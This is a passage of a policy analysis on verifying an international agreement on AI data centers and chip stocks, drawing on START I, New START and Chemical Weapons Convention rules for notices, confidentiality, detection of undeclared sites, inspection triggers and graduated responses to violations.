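President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and the proposed rule seems to have been dropped as a result. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI policies, described the rule as not yet enacted in November 2024. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Report*, a White House list of regulatory and deregulatory actions completed in fiscal 2025, does not include it. This is weak evidence that the rule was dropped, because a proposal can sit unfinished for years. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, so another president could revive the idea without a new law if Congress has kept that act's survey powers in force.

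Export controls might have supplied some of the same information. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that most countries could have exceeded their caps on American chips if providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. It later drafted another that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, but withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

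The main American commitment of 2026 is the accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarized its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the framework binding. These commitments do not require companies to give a government a list of their data centers, though an auditor might one day check such a list.

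The European Union requires data centers to report each year, under a rule it adopted to save energy. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a regulation of 2024 apply to data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power, whose operators must report data such as floor area, electricity and water use. Sites used only for defense are exempt. A site with about 550 H100-equivalents would meet the threshold, but operators do not have to report the number of AI chips. A site that opened in January 2026 would not have to report its first full year until May 2027. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model's training passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but that notice covers the model, not the site.

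Under China's 2023 energy review measures, officials must review a project before construction if it will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of only about 570 kW. They should therefore already have a file on almost every large AI site in China. The EU and China could build on their existing systems, while the United States would have to start almost from scratch.

### What START I let governments publish

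START I had separate rules for what a government could know and what it could publish. The commission that handled the treaty's details set most of the publication rules on May 4, 1994. The State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) sorts the notices into groups. No notice could be published immediately, and only the original 1990 figures had no waiting period.

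| Information | When a party could publish it |
|---|---|
| Figures for September 1, 1990, without coordinates | At once |
| New facilities, changes of category, closures, new silos and six-month updates | Three months after the activity ended |
| Mobile launcher movements, exercises and corrections to earlier notices | Three months after the activity ended, unless the side that supplied the information objected |
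| Boundary changes, accidental losses and mobile missiles' serial numbers | Not allowed |
| Coordinates in notices | Not allowed |

A party could never publish the original text of the other side's notices, even after three months, but it could show the information to officials who needed it for treaty work. The two sides also had to agree on the secrecy of any new kind of notice before using it. A compute agreement should copy this last rule, because it will probably need new kinds of notice as the hardware changes.

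Coordinates had extra protection. Governments could send them separately from the other figures in the six-month updates, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. The State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Agreements* show that a side could publish the coordinates and site diagrams it had supplied for the database, but not the other side's. The US government kept the diagrams from the public but gave copies to the Senate, according to an official analysis reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

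Under New START, each party could publish details of its own forces but needed the other's agreement to publish details of the other's forces, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In practice, the governments published less than this allowed. They released total numbers twice a year and classified the rest, according to FAS's *New START Data Exchange*, though the United States gave out fuller figures on request. The totals that the United States made public in May 2023 were "a small portion" of its database, according to the State Department (2023).

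For compute, governments could publish each country's total capacity twice a year and keep the site entries confidential. Outside researchers, such as Epoch AI, could then compare the total with their own estimates. A total far too low would embarrass the country, even if nobody could tell which site was missing.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies

START I's rules protected military secrets, and they would need additions to protect commercial ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex for this purpose. The government that supplies information can designate it as confidential, and the OPCW may request only what it needs. Staff see confidential data only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job, which is about as long as companies expect an AI server to be useful.

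Member governments can still ask for the list of declared Schedule 2 plant sites, so the annex does not hide the plants from other states. The annex also protects the OPCW from liability when one of its employees leaks confidential information. A special commission can consider such disputes, but a company whose plans reached a competitor would have trouble recovering its losses. AI companies would probably want a compensation fund, since early knowledge of a large project could be worth far more than most information about a chemical plant.

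Former inspectors would be a bigger problem in AI than in the chemical industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who had read the plans of five companies could easily get a job at a sixth. A secrecy agreement would forbid the inspector from passing on the plans, but nobody could stop him or her from using them to judge what the new employer should build. A paid waiting period of a year or two before taking such a job would help.

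The Commerce Department's proposal shows how easy it is to neglect confidentiality in a reporting system. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, yet companies would have sent their quarterly notices by email. Under the missile treaties, governments sent notices over a dedicated line, even though the information was far less commercial.

### Whether the notices would help an attacker

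An enemy could use a list of a country's largest AI sites to choose which buildings to bomb or sabotage first. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the "transparency-security tradeoff," because the openness needed to show compliance may make a state less secure. START I's secrecy rules don't solve it, because they kept coordinates from the public but not from the rival military, which was the most likely attacker. Both sides could accept this because their silos were hardened, their submarines could hide at sea and their mobile launchers could scatter, but a data center has none of these protections.

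Supporters of reporting can reply that large sites are already visible, which is largely true of the American sites above 100 MW that Epoch AI tracks. Harack and colleagues also expect states to be able to follow each other's computing and power investments in broad outline without any cooperation. But a complete list would cover about twice as much computing capacity as Epoch AI's, and the argument doesn't apply to a 10 MW site that looks like a hospital or to equipment inside a building. Notices should therefore leave out details such as which network room a whole campus depends on. Inspectors who need a floor plan could see it on arrival and leave it there.

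Even coordinates as coarse as START I's would be precise enough to find a large data center. Naming only the municipality would hide a 10 MW site better, but it would also stop the other side from matching the entry to a building, which is much of the entry's purpose.

Capacity ranges have the same drawback. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies report Schedule 3 production in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. If an AI site's entry gave a range of 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, the site could grow from 110,000 to 190,000 without a change to its entry. The extra 80,000 could fill seven 10 MW sites. Ranges are suitable for the public, but the other government needs exact figures.

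Delaying publication helps protect the locations of things that move. By the time a government could publish a notice about a mobile-missile exercise, the launchers had returned three months earlier. A data center will still be in the same place years later, so delaying publication of its coordinates only postpones the risk. Delay is more useful for delivery dates and other plans that soon become outdated.

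An international body could hold the exact entries and release them only for inspections, though its database would be an obvious target for hackers. Alternatively, governments could keep the entries themselves and exchange a hash of each one. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing any part of the text almost certainly changes the string. When inspectors chose an entry, the government holding it would reveal it, and the inspectors would recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the entry. Each entry would need to include a long random number, because otherwise the other side could guess likely entries and compare their hashes with the ones it had received.

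This method would protect the sites that inspectors had not chosen. But an analyst who noticed an unfamiliar building could no longer look it up. The analyst's government would have to ask the other side to reveal the matching entry, and the request would show what the analyst's government had found by satellite. The trade looks worthwhile for smaller and classified sites, but not for a gigawatt campus that anyone can find in a commercial satellite photograph.

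### Plans that competitors could use

Companies may worry more about competitors, landowners and utilities learning of a site than about an attack on it. If a developer has to report a site before securing the land, the seller may raise the price. A notice sent after ground-breaking avoids this, because the developer already controls the plot. It doesn't fully protect the power supply, because a site may still be waiting for its grid connection long after work begins, as Colossus 1 was.

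Campus notices need an exception for the same reason. An owner that plans eight buildings but has bought land for only four should be able to leave out the other four until it controls the land for them. The other side would lose little, because each later building would still need its own chip notice.

Domestic confidentiality law would cover part of the remaining risk. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can't publish a company's confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defense. But US law doesn't control what a Chinese official does with a notice, and Chinese companies could reasonably worry about what US officials would do with theirs. This problem did not arise under START I, because the two militaries were not competing for customers.

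The safest arrangement would be for the national authority to keep early plans within the country and send the other government only what the agreement requires. It could collect six-month forecasts, as Commerce proposed, and use them to check that construction notices arrive on time. The other government would get less warning, which matters most for projects built as quickly as Colossus 1.

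## Finding undeclared sites and handling late or missing notices

Notices cover only what a party chooses to report. If a government leaves a site off its list, the other side has to find the site by its own means and then get an explanation. The missile treaties had fairly weak tools for both, and undeclared compute sites would usually be harder to find than undeclared missile bases.

### What START I allowed when something looked wrong

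Under START I, the parties relied mainly on satellites to find undeclared weapons. If analysts saw something odd, their government could ask about it privately or raise it in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, or in the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START. Delegations to both commissions met in private and could act only by agreement. Neither commission had a judge to settle disputes, so a dispute could last for years, as the one over converted Trident tubes did.

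START I also had "suspect-site inspections," but the term is misleading. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains that they applied only to facilities on an agreed list, so inspectors could not use them to visit other places they suspected. Their only purpose was to help confirm that nobody at the listed facilities was secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages. They also counted against the quota for data update inspections, so each one meant one fewer check on a declared base.

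A government that spotted a suspicious building in a forest therefore had no right to send inspectors there. It could propose a special visit through the commission, but the other side could refuse. The United States was partly responsible for this limit. In the 1987 INF talks it had asked for the right to inspect almost anywhere, then lost interest once officials considered what the same right would let Soviet inspectors see. New START dropped suspect-site inspections.

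Despite this weakness, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, though an undiscovered violation would not be in the record. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older system, which concentrated on declared nuclear plants, did worse. It repeatedly missed undeclared plants, most seriously in Iraq.

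A secret AI cluster is probably closer to the nuclear plants than to a secret missile force, which needs factories, crews, bases and flight tests that give the other side many chances to notice it. The cluster needs chips, electricity, cooling and a small staff, and its owner can test it indoors.

### How New START's reporting broke down

The United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. By the summer of 2022 the United States wanted to resume them, but on August 8 Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that Russia was temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. The ministry complained that sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept Russian inspectors out of the United States while American inspectors faced no similar obstacles. The US government denied that it was blocking Russian inspections.

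New START allowed temporary exemptions only in exceptional cases, but Russia exempted all its sites at once. An AI agreement that allows exemptions should limit how many sites can be exempt and for how many days.

The consultative commission was the obvious place to settle this. The two sides planned to meet in Cairo on November 29, 2022, but Russia postponed the session the day before. On January 31, 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the commission on time, but did not accuse Russia of exceeding the limits on weapons.

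Three weeks later, on February 21, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty but not withdrawing from it. He argued that the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and could not also expect to inspect them. The Foreign Ministry added that Russia would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

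The United States offered to keep exchanging the six-month updates, but Russia declined, so the United States withheld its own detailed update in March. On June 1 it also stopped sending notices about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and ended the exchange of flight-test data. The State Department described these steps as proportionate and reversible countermeasures, meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia did not return to compliance, so both governments lost information.

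The United States lost some knowledge of Russia's forces as a result, but the loss was limited. In its report on 2024, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It thought Russia might have gone slightly over, but saw no large-scale breach. Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, though they can reveal a big build-up.

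### The notices that continued

In 2023, both sides said they would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of each launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. The United States also said it would keep giving notice of major bomber exercises under a 1989 agreement.

These notices survived partly because they rest on separate agreements, so neither Russia's suspension of New START nor the treaty's expiry ended them. They are also useful to the sender, because the other side could mistake an unannounced missile launch for an attack, and a notice reveals little about the size of the sender's forces.

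An AI agreement could copy the legal arrangement by putting its simplest notices, such as the locations of the largest sites, in a separate text without inspections. The incentive is harder to copy, because a new data center won't be mistaken for an incoming missile. A government would therefore have less reason to keep reporting new data centers when relations are bad.

### From expiry to December 2026

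In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two governments signed no such agreement, and the treaty ended on February 5, 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks began.

When the six months ended, Kommersant reported that Washington had shown no interest in Moscow's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source knew of no current dialogue and saw no point in new Russian proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

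On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the declaration set no time frame and included no arms control commitments. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also covers the planned discussions. Even if they go well, an exchange of site data like New START's looks a long way off.

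### Satellites, heat and electricity

Published estimates of how well hidden data centers can be found come from outside researchers, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centers down to about 10 MW, relying on a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

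Four sites are too few to show that small data centers cannot be detected. A method that found them half the time would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. But the result for larger data centers may be too optimistic for a treaty, because it assumes owners are not trying to hide them.

Researchers who study known sites also have sources that they would lack for a secret one. Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, earlier research and satellite images. For one American site, its researchers combined land use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In a country that kept its permits secret and controlled its press, they would have had only the pictures.

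Heat is a useful clue because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A 100 MW site must remove about 100 MW of heat, day and night. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising for this reason. But an infrared image does not show what produces the heat, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run hot around the clock.

Power supply can also help reveal a large data center. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large data center today gets its power through buried lines, and they point out that transmission lines to plants with comparable demand are visible even in public satellite images. They add that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. However, a 1 MW data center would be harder to identify this way, because very many ordinary customers use that much power.

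Better chips will make all these methods less effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If satellites can't reliably find sites below 10 MW, they might miss sites holding up to about 11,000 H100-equivalents today. At that rate, the limit would rise to about 18,000 in a year and 28,000 in two.

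### Chip sales and insiders

Sales records can show that chips are missing even if nobody has identified the building that houses them. But smuggling has already put many chips outside those records. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, enough to fill 60 sites of 10 MW. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling went unnoticed, or how many of the diverted chips ended up in China.

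The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more hopeful. In its scenario, the United States and China jointly regulate AI, and *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group assumes that most chips are in data centers too large to hide and that customer records lead to the rest. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's world stock would be around 525,000 H100-equivalents.

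That estimate looks optimistic next to the smuggling figures. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 was about 3 percent of the world's stock, twice the share that the forecasters expect to remain hidden. Inspectors would probably find some smuggled chips in large Chinese data centers, where they may be running openly. To reach 98.5 percent, inspectors would have to find at least half of the smuggled chips, for which they would have no reliable sales records, and nearly all the chips that weren't smuggled.

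*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that makers of specialized data center equipment other than chips could also supply documents that reveal hidden sites. This would help most with large orders, since a small site can use the same cooling units as an office.

Insiders may be the best source of information about small sites. Wasil and colleagues describe the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. In one case, three people shared $83 million after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Arms control also has a precedent, in which an Iranian exile group made the Natanz enrichment plant public in 2002.

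A reward works best when the informant can collect it safely. An employee of an American cloud company could hire a lawyer, while someone in a secret government project might face prison. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing employees regularly, so that talking to an inspector would not by itself identify anyone as an informant. But inspectors can only interview people they know about, and they may not know about the staff of an undeclared site.

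### A gigawatt campus and 3,000 chips

The table compares the New Carlisle campus with a hypothetical cluster of 3,000 H100s in an ordinary building. It assumes that the cluster uses as much power per chip as Colossus 1 and that both sites run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| | New Carlisle | 3,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 818,000 H100-equivalents | 3,000 H100-equivalents |
| Electricity | More than 1 GW | About 4 MW |
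| View from above | Large buildings, cooling plant and substations | Cooling units that could belong to many businesses |
| Share of the world's AI chips | About 2 percent | Less than 0.01 percent |
| People who would know | Probably thousands | Perhaps a few dozen |
| Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 21 minutes | 4 days |

A rival government would almost certainly find the campus even without a notice, so it would use a notice mainly to learn what was inside and when the next building would open. A notice might be the only available evidence of the small cluster, but if the threshold for notices were 10 MW, the cluster's owner would not have to send one.

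Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden capacity only when an agreement starts. That is a good reason to do most of the searching in the first year. But this only works if tracking is perfect, and some chips will go missing when sites close or sell their equipment, so inspectors would still need a way to visit an undeclared building later.

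### Inspections that start automatically

Under many treaties, inspectors can visit a suspicious site only after somebody accuses a government. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand such visits, called challenge inspections, since 1997, but there is no public record of any member doing so. In a proposal from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to challenge a violator with a powerful patron. They propose that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, without an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data that companies volunteered.

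The idea would help a small country that did not want to offend Washington or Beijing. It would matter less between those two governments, which readily accuse each other. A government could also still refuse the visit. Russia closed its bases to inspectors even though it had accepted inspections under New START that required no accusation.

False alarms are a more practical difficulty. Suppose a country has 2,000 sites with a steady load above 10 MW, mostly factories, mines and declared data centers, and five of the 2,000 are undeclared AI sites. A trigger catches 90 percent of the undeclared sites but also flags 5 percent of the others:

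Correct alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

False alarms: 1,995 × 0.05 ≈ 100

Only about 4 percent of the alarms would be correct, and at START I's rate of 28 inspections a year, inspectors would need almost four years to visit every flagged site. They could instead visit only the sites where another kind of evidence, such as missing chips or unexplained cooling equipment, also raises an alarm. If that evidence is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those in the power data, about nine sites would still be flagged, four of them correctly. Inspectors could visit all nine in a few months.

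The trigger should require at least two kinds of evidence, preferably including one that the suspected government does not supply. A government that hides a data center can also alter its grid records, but it would find it harder to alter another country's satellite images or a foreign manufacturer's sales figures.

### Whether better assurance leads to new demands

In early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, published by the defense website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) uses this episode to argue that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough, because governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept.

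Daley thinks AI would make this problem circular. To show that it is complying, a government has to reveal data that may also expose its military projects or its companies' methods. It therefore restricts access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because better software can extract more secrets from the same data, including data that a rival stored years earlier.

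The history of START supports only part of this. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation's working group did use remaining doubts to argue against New START, but the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, even though it had fewer kinds of inspection than START I. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, which suggests that modest access can make governments more comfortable with further access. In Daley's favor, a data center's records may reveal a company's whole research program, while a missile count reveals little beyond the number of missiles.

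How serious the problem is depends on what an agreement monitors. Daley's example, a rule requiring governments to declare large training runs, would need detailed records of how chips are used. A list of sites with their total computing power reveals much less, and most of that information is already public for many American sites. The problem is more serious for the Uppsala network, because data collected continuously from cloud services and power grids could show when a developer starts a large run. A more sensitive trigger would need more of this data.

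Daley proposes separating evidence of compliance from all other information and letting the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. A meter used as a trigger could report only whether a site's monthly load fell within its declared range, instead of sending a reading every second. This would hide most of a developer's schedule but still reveal a hall full of undeclared chips. Daley concedes that nobody has shown such a system to work against a determined government, so starting with coarse data seems wise.

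### Three responses to three failures

The missile treaties gave parties few responses between complaining in the commission and suspending the whole treaty. Daley recommends graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access. The table shows how an agreement on compute sites might apply that idea to invented cases. All the time periods in it are suggestions.

| Case | Immediate step | Consequence if confirmed |
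|---|---|---|
| A chip notice arrives ten days late | Record it and ask for a short explanation | The chips stay off until the full notice period has passed |
| A declared site holds 30,000 H100-equivalents more than reported | An answer within five days and a visit within two weeks | Extra inspections for a year, and longer notice for later expansions |
| An unlisted building holds 20,000 H100-equivalents | A visit within 48 hours, with no servers leaving in the meantime | A full count, checks of the owner's other buildings, and talks between ministers |

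Suppose a notice is due 30 days before the first rack is installed but arrives only 20 days before. The other side has lost some warning, but no unreported chips are running. If the owner has to delay installation by the missing ten days, the penalty is proportional to the lateness and nobody has to negotiate it. For a building with 50,000 chips, the delay would cost about $60 million in lost rent at SpaceX's price, which is enough to give owners a strong reason to file on time.

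The same ten-day delay would be much more serious after the racks arrived. At xAI's pace at Colossus 1, the owner could install 34,000 chips before the notice came. The response should therefore depend on how many chips ran unreported and for how long, not only on how late the notice was.

The unreported expansion needs an inspection, because a training run on 30,000 extra H100-equivalents could reach MIRI's limit in under ten hours. The omission may still be innocent, for instance if the building's owner and its tenant each thought the other had filed the notice. Inspectors could compare delivery records with the date new cooling equipment first appeared in satellite images. An owner who reported the chips a week late should be treated differently from one who concealed them for months.

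Inspectors urgently need to learn what is inside the unlisted building before anyone can move the contents. If the host government says it is a cryptocurrency mine, a small team could look at randomly chosen racks and leave without seeing anything else. If the team finds AI chips, inspectors should trace their serial numbers and try to establish who knew about the site. A government that discovers a company's secret site, reports it and punishes the owner has mostly kept its side of the agreement. If the government built the site itself, it has broken the agreement, and the other side should be free to suspend benefits of similar value, such as access to its chip market.

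Refusing a visit should count as a violation with its own deadline, because otherwise a government could keep every case at the stage of discussion. The other side should be slow to retaliate by withholding its own site notices. The United States lost little when it did this in 2023, since Russia had already stopped sending data. But doing it early in a dispute would leave both governments with less information when they trusted each other least. Withholding forecasts of future capacity would be a milder first step.

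### How innocent late notices hide serious ones

Graded responses only work if officials can tell which cases deserve attention. In the earlier example, 100 large sites sent about 1,400 notices a year. If 23 percent of them were late, as with the chemical declarations that governments owed for 2023, officials would face 322 late notices. Suppose three of these conceal something serious and the staff can investigate only 30 a year. If they choose at random, they have about a 25 percent chance of picking at least one of the three.

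If better rules cut the innocent delays to 28, only 31 late notices would remain. With the same budget and detection equipment, the staff could investigate all but one of them, including at least two of the three serious cases.

Too many late notices also give a cheater an excuse. An owner who files three weeks late can blame the software or a subcontractor, which is plausible if hundreds of others have said the same that year. Officials may stop asking why notices are late, because each inquiry takes time and nearly all end with an apology.

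Automatic filing and reminders from the national authority should prevent most innocent delays. For notices due after an event, a grace period of two or three days would remove many trivial cases. It should not apply to the first chips at a new site, because an owner building at xAI's pace could add 10,000 more in three days. Officials should then investigate the remaining cases with the most unreported chips first, along with a few small ones chosen at random so that owners can't count on small cases being ignored.
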